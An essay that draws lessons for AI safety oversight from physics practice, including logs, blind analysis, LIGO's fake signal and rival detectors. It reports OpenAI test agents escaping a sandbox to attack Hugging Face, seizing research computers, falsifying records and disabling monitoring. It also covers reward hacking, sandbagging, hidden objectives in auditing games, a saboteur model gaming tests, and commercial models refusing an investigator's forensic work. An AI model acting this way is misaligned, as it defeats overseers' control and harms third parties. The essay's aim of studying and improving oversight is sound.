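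When responding to the attack, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models its staff tried refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Nobody had planned for this, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead. OpenAI later gave the company access to models for trusted security teams, but this access would have been more useful a week earlier. Labs could arrange such access in advance for any company that holds sensitive AI data.

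### METR's outside investigation

OpenAI also invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one visit but invited them back when they raised questions and noted that their data were incomplete.

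They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. CERN had also revised its first account of the magnets. In both cases, the fuller investigation happened because somebody kept asking questions after the first explanation.

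METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed, except where the report noted otherwise. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they described as often unreliable.

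METR also openly acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. The LHC inquiry was not fully independent either, because CERN's Director-General chose the investigators. But they examined how the machine had been built and protected, which is closer to what METR had to leave out. According to The Decoder's account of METR's proposals, a full independent inquiry would need to examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

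### What a common log would have added

The clearest missed chance came in May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know this. When they rebuilt the software store, they wiped the message board without realising what it was, and testing resumed. If the team had recorded its observation in a logbook that security staff searched after every outage, they might have recognised the pattern before the agents reached Hugging Face. Such a record helps only if somebody looks at it, as the stored temperatures at CERN show. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise and strengthen the company's incident response.

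A log shared between companies would have been of limited help, because the worst of the attack on Hugging Face was over by the time the company announced it. But agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had gained full control of a group of its research computers. If Hugging Face had been able to post the stolen credentials to a confidential channel on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched its records for them that day and perhaps stopped the agents three days sooner. Hugging Face could not have used the Frontier Model Forum's channel, because it was not a member. A useful network has to include likely victims as well as the companies whose models may cause the damage.

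Data-quality flags might have prevented more. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may just have been very hard, but METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Labs that run the same public test could combine their lists of unsolved tasks, and the test's developers could check those first and remove the broken ones. This would work much like ATLAS's list of good data and would reveal almost nothing about any lab's model.

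AI developers would have to flag bad training data faster than physicists flag bad measurements. ATLAS can remove an hour of noisy data a month later and repeat the analysis. OpenAI found that more complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training had then reinforced them. Deleting the bad episodes afterwards does not undo what a model has learned from them. The developer would need to catch them before the model trained on them, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

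The agents also tampered with the evidence, a problem physicists don't expect with instruments such as calorimeters. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, making one command look like another. A common log for AI incidents should therefore take its entries from monitoring systems that the agents cannot alter, and people should be able to add to it without using the agents' software.

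### When a fault can lead to a lawsuit

CERN had little reason to hide its accident. Thousands of physicists were waiting for the machine and would have noticed it was off. The accident damaged CERN's own equipment, and no competitor was ready to take its users. As an intergovernmental organisation, CERN also has broad immunity from lawsuits. A physicist who reports a faulty sensor risks even less, perhaps some embarrassment and extra repair work.

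California sued OpenAI on 16 November after OpenAI's agents harmed another company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

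Some of California's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's own publications. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, and a month later it published research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. The attorney general cites both, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. A cautious lawyer at another lab might now advise colleagues to publish less, or even to put less in writing.

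But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. The attorney general says the company refused to give details of the rest and answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already available. No court has ruled on these claims, and some of the undisclosed cases may have been minor. But if the figures are right, voluntary disclosure left out about two thirds of the incidents, so other labs could not learn from them.

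Aviation has a way to protect early warnings without excusing the conduct they report. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine her or suspend her licence for it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Under federal law, people who sue for damages after a crash also can't use the official accident investigators' report as evidence, though they can gather the same facts themselves.

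A similar rule for AI could protect a lab that promptly reported a near miss in a shared log, as long as it had not acted recklessly or harmed anyone outside the lab. The state could still investigate and use the lab's ordinary records. Under this rule, the OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May could have warned other labs at little legal risk. The rule would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because by then the agents had broken into somebody else's computers.

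## Reviewing a result before it is published

Physicists can reach the wrong conclusion even with good data and an honest log of every fault. All the qualified members of a collaboration sign its papers, so a mistake by a handful of people embarrasses thousands. Members therefore review one another's results at length before submitting them to a journal. LIGO once tested its review with a fake discovery, and OPERA's review failed publicly, with press coverage around the world. Most readers cannot check the safety reports that AI companies publish on their new models.

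### One paper's route through CMS

Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* describes the work behind a paper that CMS sent to a journal in June 2020. Hannsjörg Weber, a physicist at Fermilab, and colleagues in California were looking for collisions that produce three heavy particles at once, W or Z bosons. Theory predicted such collisions, but nobody had seen one. The team first searched only for collisions that produce three W bosons, found none, and published that result in March 2019. It then added Z bosons to the search, brought in more institutes and spent nine months reworking its method.

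A CMS analysis begins with a proposal to the conveners, the physicists who coordinate a working group on a subject such as the Higgs boson. If the conveners accept the proposal, they add it to a database where every member can see who is working on what and offer to join. The team describes its work in an analysis note, an internal document with far more technical detail than the published paper. SPRACE's *CMS Physics Analysis*, a guide by a Brazilian group in the collaboration, calls these notes essential to every later step.

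When the conveners think the work is ready, the team freezes its documents for a week so that colleagues can read them, and then presents the analysis to the working group. CMS admits that these discussions can get heated. An analysis review committee, usually three members who did not work on the analysis, questions the team for at least two weeks. The committee judges the work but does not have to repeat the analysis.

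Until this point, Weber's team had not looked at the part of the data that would show whether the three bosons were there, because the conveners and the committee had to approve the method first. Once they did, the team looked and saw the signal within hours.

CMS then invited all its members to comment on the draft. Some who were not experts on the subject misread the results in a way the team had not foreseen, so the team rewrote parts of the paper. CMS also asks particular institutes for a review. Its group at CERN gets such a request every four to six weeks, according to CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*. Two volunteers collect comments and present the draft to the group. They should call a mistake "incorrect" rather than "wrong", and suggest a better sentence when they dislike one. This tact is useful because they will soon be sending their own drafts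 to the same colleagues.

| Stage | Who can hold up the paper | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The working group's conveners | No fixed time |
| Pre-approval | The conveners, after questions from the group | One week to read the documents |
| Committee review | The analysis review committee | At least two weeks |
| Looking at the hidden data | The conveners and the committee | No fixed time |
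| Approval | The physics coordinator, with the committee's advice | Another week to read the documents |
| Collaboration-wide review | Any signatory can raise an objection that the team must answer | Two weeks or more |
| Final reading | The publications committee | No fixed time |
| CERN's approval | A committee of CERN's physics department | About a week, or two days if urgent |

CERN's *Committee approval process* gives the waiting time at CERN, and Fermilab's *The ICHEP race condition* gives the weeks for the earlier stages. The Fermilab article describes how CMS prepared for a conference in August 2016. CMS froze its analyses on 24 June and aimed to approve them by 22 July. The accelerator was working so well that most of the data arrived during the review. Reviewers began with about a third of the collisions, and the teams added the rest as they arrived. CMS presented about 40 results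 that way. Weber's paper needed four months of review, partly because physicists are stricter with colleagues who claim to have found something new.

Journals send CMS papers to anonymous referees, who rarely ask for major changes. CMS takes this as a sign that its own review is good. It may also mean that a couple of outsiders can't find many problems in a paper that depends on a detector they have never used.

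### Why physicists hide the answer from themselves

Weber's team was doing a blind analysis, in which physicists fix their method before they look at the data that will give the answer. Every analysis needs rules, called cuts, for which collisions to keep. A team might keep only collisions that produced a particle above a certain energy, and several different limits may be equally defensible. If the physicists can see how each limit changes the result, they may choose the limit that gives the result they like, without intending to cheat.

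Suppose a team is looking for a particle that does not exist. It sorts its collisions into ten groups by energy and by the part of the detector that recorded them. Ordinary processes should put 100 collisions in each group, give or take 10. The team counts 112, 91, 108, 97, 85, 115, 103, 94, 109 and 86. These add up to 1,000, the number it would expect without a new particle.

If the team has already seen these counts, it can find reasons to drop the five low groups. It might say that one part of the detector was noisy and that low-energy particles are hard to measure. The other five groups contain 547 collisions, where the team would expect 500. The standard deviation for an expected count of 500 is about √500, or 22, so the excess of 47 is about 2.1 standard deviations. A team that had chosen those five groups in advance would see an excess this large by chance about once in 56 attempts.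 But a team that always keeps the high groups will find about 40 extra collisions on average, even though there is no particle.

Particle physicists normally require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery, so they would not announce this one. A few more choices of the same kind could bring it much closer to that threshold. In a blind analysis, the team would choose its groups using simulations along with data that could not contain the particle. It could still drop a noisy part of the detector, but without knowing whether that helped or hurt its case.

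### LIGO's fake discovery

As a precaution, LIGO and Virgo also agreed to blind injections, in which a few colleagues secretly add a fake signal to the data. LIGO had been planning these tests since at least 2007, when its *Blind Injection* proposed that a small committee choose the signals' properties and times at random. LIGO scientists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein describe the best-known injection in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*.

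About five people knew whether any signals had been faked, and many of the top managers were not among them. This small group could imitate a gravitational wave by nudging a detector's mirrors with a magnetic field. This left traces in certain data channels, which everyone else promised not to open. The analysts knew that the data might contain one fake, several or none.

On 16 September 2010 an automatic alert woke Kanner, then a doctoral student, at 2.40 a.m. The plots showed the rising "chirp" that physicists expected from two merging black holes. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed the signal by phone for half an hour, then sent robotic telescopes a request to look for a flash of light. They nicknamed the event the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

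For the next six months, the collaborations treated the signal as real. They calculated that noise would produce such a signal only once in 7,000 years, and they looked for an instrument fault that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart. A separate detection committee reviewed the work. About 700 scientists argued about the wording of the paper, including whether they had a "detection" or only "evidence". They compromised on "Evidence for the Direct Detection".

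On 14 March 2011, about 300 gravitational-wave researchers met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. They voted unanimously to announce that they had detected a gravitational wave, and opened the champagne. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope he had been carrying for months and told them the signal was fake.

The fake signals used to test a review need checking too. LIGO's analysts had reported two black holes in Canis Major, but the details in the envelope were for a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. Within hours, LIGO reported, the analysts traced the mismatch to errors in the injection. The people who injected the signal had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a reversed sign at one detector. When the analysts allowed for these errors, they got the right answer.

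The exercise proved useful when a real signal arrived in September 2015, because the collaborations could reuse the checklist from 2010 and set up a similar detection committee. Kanner and Weinstein remembered the first days as surprisingly calm. But because the collaborations sometimes injected fake signals, their colleagues also had to rule out a fake. They opened the secret channels, found nothing, and searched dozens of others in case a disgruntled insider had planted the signal. They announced the discovery five months after the signal arrived.

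Kanner and Weinstein think the possibility of a fake kept everyone honest, since optimists had a reason to doubt the signal and sceptics had to take it seriously. The Big Dog shows that hundreds of people could recognise a convincing signal and agree on what to say about it. It is weaker evidence that they would have rejected a false one, because the injectors had made the signal look as real as they could. OPERA faced a different test a few months later, when an instrument fault happened to resemble a discovery.

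### OPERA's neutrinos

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in central Italy, recorded neutrinos that CERN had sent from 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are tiny particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. The physicists measured the distance to within 20 centimetres and used satellites to synchronise the clocks at both ends. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. Light travels about 18 metres in that time. The result was six standard deviations from zero.

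This was a blind analysis too. The team first worked with outdated timing corrections, which gave a meaningless early arrival of 1,048.5 nanoseconds. It applied the current corrections of 987.8 nanoseconds and saw the actual result only after finishing the statistical work.

Some OPERA members wanted more checks before the result was made public. In early September the argument became so lively that the collaboration held a vote, according to Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011). A majority supported spokesperson Antonio Ereditato's plan to post the paper online, present it at seminars and send it to a journal later. OPERA announced the result on 23 September. About ten senior members, out of roughly 170 people who could sign, left their names off the paper.

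Caren Hagner, who led the group from Hamburg University, was one of the dissenters. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she told Physics World. The dissenters wanted somebody to repeat the statistical analysis independently. They also wanted a second timing measurement from another part of the detector, for which the team would have had to measure its cables very precisely. Ereditato replied that nobody outside had found a mistake and that "as experimentalists we have done everything we can".

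CERN soon helped with the statistical question by sending neutrinos in very short bursts, so that OPERA could time each one separately. The 20 neutrinos it detected seemed as early as the previous ones, because their timing relied on the same faulty clock signal.

The signal reached the underground clock through an optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long. The team had measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 and 2007. When the team measured it again in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer. By the middle of February the physicists had found the cause, a connector that was not plugged in properly. Less light was getting through, so the electronics at the far end reacted late. The detector's clock therefore ran behind, which made the neutrinos look early. An oscillator in the clock was also running at slightly the wrong frequency, which had the opposite effect.

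With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was less than the measurement's uncertainty, so the result was consistent with their travelling at the speed of light. The loose cable alone would have made them appear 73 nanoseconds early. That probably wouldn't have looked much stranger than 61, though Physics World suggested it would have been too implausible to believe. OPERA told its funding agencies and host laboratories about the two possible faults, as Physics World reported, and admitted them publicly on 22 February 2012. Its leaders resigned at the end of March, according to Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*.

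The blind analysis worked, but it could not have prevented the error. Blinding stops physicists from choosing the answer they want, and the cable would have given them the same wrong answer whatever they wanted. The statistics were also sound. The review failed when the collaboration relied on a majority vote, rather than a measurement, to decide whether to go public. The whole claim depended on the delay in one fibre, which nobody had checked for four years. A committee like the one at CMS might have asked when each part of the timing system was last measured.

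Recording dissent worked better, because other physicists could see from the missing names that people who knew the detector had doubts. Hagner was right about outsiders, who could not have found a loose connector by reading the paper. The second timing measurement she and others wanted used the same fibre, so by itself it would have given the same wrong result. But measuring all the cables in preparation for it might have exposed the fault before the press conference.

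### Reviewing an AI safety report

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model performed in safety tests. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. Its staff are often working towards a release date, and they hope for a low score on dangerous abilities, so their mistakes are likely to make the model look safer than it is.

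A company could write a test plan before its staff see any results. For a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the plan would fix the questions, the number of attempts at each, the tools the model may use and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. Without a plan, the testers could do what the team with ten groups did. They might drop a few "badly worded" questions that the model happened to answer well. The company could file the plan with a body such as SAFA and explain any later change in the system card.

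Staff should also explore the model freely, since no one writing a test plan would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face. They would only have to report these findings separately from the results of planned tests. If they tried 50 ways to make a model lie and one worked, they should also report the 49 that failed.

Three people who did not run the tests, at least one of them from outside the company, could then review the draft. In CMS, the reviewers sign the paper and suffer if it is wrong. The company's own reviewers work for an employer that wants to launch the product, and its chief executive can overrule them. They would need the right to publish their objections, or at least to send them to the board of directors.

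Recording dissent is the easiest of these practices to adopt. A lab could report in its system card how many of the people who tested the model declined to sign the conclusions, and give their reasons in a paragraph. But Hagner worked for a university, and OPERA's spokesperson could not dismiss her. An employee of an AI company risks losing a salary and perhaps valuable shares, so few would refuse openly. An outside reviewer could collect the objections and publish them without names.

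### Planted flaws and auditing games

AI researchers already have a version of the blind injection, called an auditing game. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit in March 2025. It trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, instead of serving its users. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model about 52 invented biases in these programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and then trained it to hide its objective. Three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but a fourth that could only talk to the model did not.

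One successful technique was to make Claude write the user's next message. Claude had learned to keep its secret when answering as an assistant, but it sometimes revealed it in full when writing as the user.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could start afresh each time, as its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains. A single agent tended to fix on an early idea, and found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

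Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by adding models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute received five models, two trained to sandbag and three trained only to behave oddly, for example by using too many double negatives. After a combined 160 hours, the auditors classified one model correctly. They wrongly identified all three of the odd models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. They did slightly better in a second round, when they could train the models themselves.

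| Game | What the auditors had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | One hidden objective | Three of four human teams succeeded |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | The same objective, with AI agents as auditors | 13% for one agent, 42% for pooled findings |
| Taylor and colleagues, December 2025 | Sandbagging models among five | One of five classified correctly, then two |
| Treutlein and colleagues, January 2026 | Three saboteurs among five models | A person with an AI agent got all five right |
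| Sheshadri and colleagues, February 2026 | One of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models | 35.5% with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

The saboteurs in the fourth game were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's method for checking its models before release. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of five models, and one researcher had two hours to judge all five from the reports. The agent's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged suspicious conversations with the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others, and the researcher caught both saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. CMS's reviewers might recognise the problem, since the summary is also the part of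 a paper that most people read.

In the largest of these games, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) let an agent make ten guesses about each model. The best tool had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue. With this tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent running on a newer model may do better.

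These percentages don't measure the same skill, because the auditors had different access, time and numbers of guesses. But they suggest that auditors who can only chat with a model will miss a good deal. The British game also shows why some of the models should have no flaw. If every model has one, an auditor who always finds something suspicious will seem skilled. LIGO's analysts knew that their data might contain no fake signal.

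SAFA could use such games when it accredits outside auditors. A lab would prepare five copies of a model, plant flaws in some of them and leave a sealed description of the flaws with SAFA. The auditors would examine all five, and SAFA would publish how many flaws they found and how many clean copies they wrongly reported as flawed. The lab would have to keep the flawed copies out of its products and delete them afterwards. It should also test the flaws before the game begins, a precaution that the people who planted fake signals in LIGO's data learned they needed.

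### When the model notices the test

Physicists hide answers from themselves to avoid biasing their analysis, but they don't need to disguise the experiment, because timing a neutrino doesn't change when it arrives. Testing an AI model may change how it behaves, because the model processes the test as input and may have learned from its training what tests look like.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. The system card would then report the test results accurately but still mislead readers about how the model behaves in use.

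In one invented scenario from Anthropic's game, an employee pressed a saboteur model to release another model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur wrote that it wanted to sabotage Anthropic and wondered whether the situation was real or a test. It refused, reasoning that if this was a test, refusing would build trust and might give it more freedom to do damage later. An auditor who read only its reply would have concluded that it had behaved well. Researchers had trained this model to be a saboteur, so its reasoning is not evidence that ordinary models think this way. Treutlein and colleagues left it to future work to study saboteurs that recognise tests and hide their aims.

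Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work. They can take the record of a task that an employee gave to an AI system, cut it off partway through and have the new model write the next step. Treutlein and colleagues used this method to measure how often their saboteur models misbehaved. After release, the company can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, and treat a large difference as a fault.

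Examining a model's internal activity may also help, because a model has less control over it than over its answers. Taylor and colleagues tried detectors that look for signs of deception in this activity. The detectors correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but harmless quirks such as the double negatives also triggered them. The most reliable remedy was to train a model briefly on one correct answer to the test, which restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging.

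None of these methods removes the problem, so a system card should report how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested, and whether it behaved better when it did. A safety score is hard to interpret without that information. Physicists similarly report the uncertainty of their instruments next to the result, and OPERA's paper listed a dozen sources of uncertainty.

### How long a release can wait

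CMS needed at least four weeks to approve a result in 2016, and the checks on LIGO's first real signal took months. AI companies would resist reviews that long because they release new models every few months. OPERA's dissenters met the same resistance when they asked for several months of checks, and OPERA found the loose connector less than five months after the announcement.

Reviewers can do much of their work before a model is finished. CMS approves an analysis method while the result is still hidden, and outside reviewers could similarly approve a lab's test plan while the model is still in training. They could then start with results from an early version and add results from the final one, much as CMS added new collision data to analyses already under review. The lab would have to repeat every important test on the final version, because the last stage of training can change how a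 model behaves.

After that, two weeks for questions would probably be enough for most models. CMS gave its review committees at least that long. The audits are fairly quick. Four people could do the British team's 160 hours of work in one week, and Anthropic's researcher needed two hours once the agent had finished. The period should be longer for models whose weights the company plans to publish, since it can't take them back the way a physics collaboration can withdraw a paper.

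Some of the checks also need to happen before the release date. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models, so a model with a hidden flaw could affect its successors before any customer sees it. The review should therefore begin before the company uses the model for this work, even if the system card comes out months later.

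## Independent checks between rival groups

OPERA's reviewers could have studied the neutrino paper for months without finding the loose connector, because they all relied on the same detector. ICARUS, a rival detector in the same underground laboratory, had its own equipment, and in March 2012 its team reported that seven of CERN's neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. CERN had planned for this kind of check at the LHC by approving two general-purpose detectors.

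### Two detectors on one ring

ATLAS and CMS sit on opposite sides of the LHC and search for the same particles, but their engineers chose different technology. CMS measures photons with crystals that flash when a photon hits them, while ATLAS uses lead plates in liquid argon. CMS bends the paths of charged particles with one very strong magnet, and ATLAS does so with a weaker magnet at its centre and a set of enormous ones further out. A fault in the crystals might produce a false sign of a particle in CMS, but it couldn't affect ATLAS.

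Neither collaboration sees the other's unfinished results, so each has a strong reason to look for its own mistakes before its rival publishes a different answer.

The two experiments are not completely independent. They record collisions of the same protons, use much of the same simulation software and compare their data with the same theoretical predictions. If theorists have miscalculated how often an ordinary process occurs, both may see an excess.

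On 4 July 2012, ATLAS and CMS each announced a new particle at about five standard deviations, a level that noise alone would reach about once in 3.5 million attempts. In their papers that summer, ATLAS reported 5.9 standard deviations and a mass of 126.0 GeV, and CMS reported 5.0 and 125.3 GeV. Each mass was uncertain by about 0.6 GeV, so the two measurements agreed. The collaborations could probably have claimed the Higgs boson some months earlier by combining their data, but that would have left no independent group to check the claim.

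### How to average two measurements

Once both groups have published, a combined result is more precise than either. The usual method gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty. For two measurements x₁ and x₂, the average and its uncertainty are:

average = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

uncertainty = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose one team measures 100 ± 3 and another measures 106 ± 4. The weights are 1/9 and 1/16, so the first team counts for 64% of the average and the second for 36%. The weighted average is 102.2 ± 2.4.

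Suppose both teams also relied on the same theoretical calculation, which could shift both results by 2 in the same direction. Averaging cannot reduce this shared error, so the physicists have to add it afterwards, as √(2.4² + 2²), which gives 102.2 ± 3.1. If they wrongly treated it as two separate errors, the uncertainty would come out at only 2.8. The mistake gets worse as more teams join. A hundred teams with independent errors of 3 would bring that part of the uncertainty down to 0.3, but the total would stay at about 2.

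The simple formula works well on real data. In 2014 ATLAS measured the Higgs boson's mass as 125.36 ± 0.41 GeV and CMS measured it as 125.02 ± 0.30 GeV. The formula gives a weighted average of 125.14 ± 0.24 GeV. The 2015 joint paper, which used the separate measurements behind each figure, gave 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV.

The joint papers needed much more work than this because ATLAS and CMS had to decide which errors they shared. They had set up a combination group with members from both experiments, which published its procedure for the Higgs search in 2011. The group agreed on one statistical test and on common names for the sources of error. Each experiment supplied a file describing how probable its data would be under different assumptions, with an adjustable parameter for each source of error. Where both experiments depended on the same theoretical prediction, the group used one shared parameter,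 so that the prediction could not be too high for ATLAS and too low for CMS. The experiments' joint 2016 paper on how the Higgs boson is produced and decays had about 4,200 adjustable parameters for sources of error.

### An excess that both experiments saw

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported a slight excess of photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, where the standard theory of particle physics predicts no particle. The excess was 3.6 standard deviations in ATLAS and 2.6 in CMS.

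These figures overstated the evidence because the physicists had searched a wide range of masses, and noise was much more likely to produce an excess somewhere in that range than at 750 GeV. After allowing for this, the ATLAS excess was 2.0 standard deviations, which noise would produce about once in 44 searches. The CMS excess was 1.2, or about once in nine.

Theorists still had some reason to be excited. ATLAS had already identified the mass to check, and noise would produce an excess like the one CMS saw at that mass only about once in 200 attempts. Combined with the 1 in 44 chance of noise producing the ATLAS excess, that gives odds of roughly 1 in 9,000. But physicists at the LHC search for so many hypothetical particles that they should expect a coincidence like this now and then. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on what the particle might be. In August 2016 both experiments presented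 about four times as much new data, and the excess was gone.

Neither collaboration had made a mistake or claimed a discovery. Two independent detectors help physicists catch faults in either one, but both can record misleading chance fluctuations at the same time, and only more data can correct for that.

### The W boson's mass

The W boson carries the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay, and theorists can predict its mass very precisely. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration published a measurement about seven standard deviations above the prediction, using data from the Tevatron, an accelerator near Chicago that closed in 2011. In September 2024 the CMS collaboration published a measurement of similar precision that agreed with the prediction.

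| Source | W mass (MeV) | Uncertainty (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| LHCb, 2021 | 80,354 | 32 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |
| Prediction used by CMS | 80,353 | 6 |

The CDF and CMS measurements differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty on that difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or 13.7 MeV, so the gap is more than five standard deviations. The formula would still give an average of 80,399 ± 7 MeV. That average would be misleading, since it lies more than three standard deviations from both measurements and looks more precise than either.

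A working group of physicists from CDF, its old Tevatron rival D0, ATLAS and LHCb had already examined the disagreement between W-mass measurements before CMS finished. In *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (2023), the group adjusted the older results to common assumptions about the inside of the proton, but this did not explain the disagreement. Results this scattered would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so the group advised against averaging all of them. The results other than CDF's agreed well and gave a combined value of 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV.

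More experiments disagree with CDF than agree with it, so an error in its analysis is the most likely explanation. But the LHC experiments share some theoretical assumptions, so the count alone does not settle the matter. The disagreement does at least show that somebody has underestimated an error. If CDF had been the only experiment able to measure the W boson so precisely, many physicists might now be looking for a new force.

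### BICEP2 and the dust

BICEP2 was a small telescope at the South Pole that studied radiation left over from the early universe. In March 2014 its team announced that it had found a swirling pattern in this radiation, which it took for a sign of gravitational waves from the first moments after the Big Bang. The team measured the strength of the waves with a ratio called r and found r = 0.20, with r = 0 ruled out at seven standard deviations.

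Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. BICEP2 had observed only at 150 gigahertz, and measurements at a single frequency can't easily separate dust from ancient radiation. The team had estimated the dust from several models, one of which used a preliminary map that the rival team behind the European satellite Planck had shown at a conference. The Keck Array, a set of similar telescopes that the BICEP2 team ran nearby, had also detected the pattern. This confirmed that the pattern was in the sky, but the Keck telescopes used the same frequency, so they could not identify its source.

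Planck had measured the same patch at 353 gigahertz, where dust shines much more brightly. In September 2014 its team reported enough dust to account for the signal, and by then the two groups had agreed to analyse their data together. They compared their maps point by point. The noise in the two instruments was unrelated, so whatever appeared in both maps came from the sky, and whatever grew brighter at 353 gigahertz in the right proportion was dust. At the end of January 2015 the groups announced that r was below 0.12 with 95% confidence and that they had found no convincing sign of gravitational waves.

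The rival's instrument was valuable because it observed at frequencies other than BICEP2's 150 gigahertz. Ten more telescopes at 150 gigahertz would only have made everybody more confident in BICEP2's mistaken conclusion. Companies and governments have begun to repeat AI evaluations on one another's models, and these checks are also valuable when they differ from the original in ways that could expose its errors.

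### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI's exchange of safety tests in 2025 came closest to having two detectors. Each company ran its tests on both its own models and the other's, so two separately designed sets of tests covered the same six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested the Claude models in four areas, using the public interface that any developer can pay for. It normally let the models reason before answering and repeated some tests without reasoning.

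The first question was whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, a hidden instruction contained a password, and simulated users tried to extract it. o3 and both Claude models never revealed it. They did almost as well on a harder version, although Opus 4 once noted in its reasoning that it was being tricked and then printed the password anyway.

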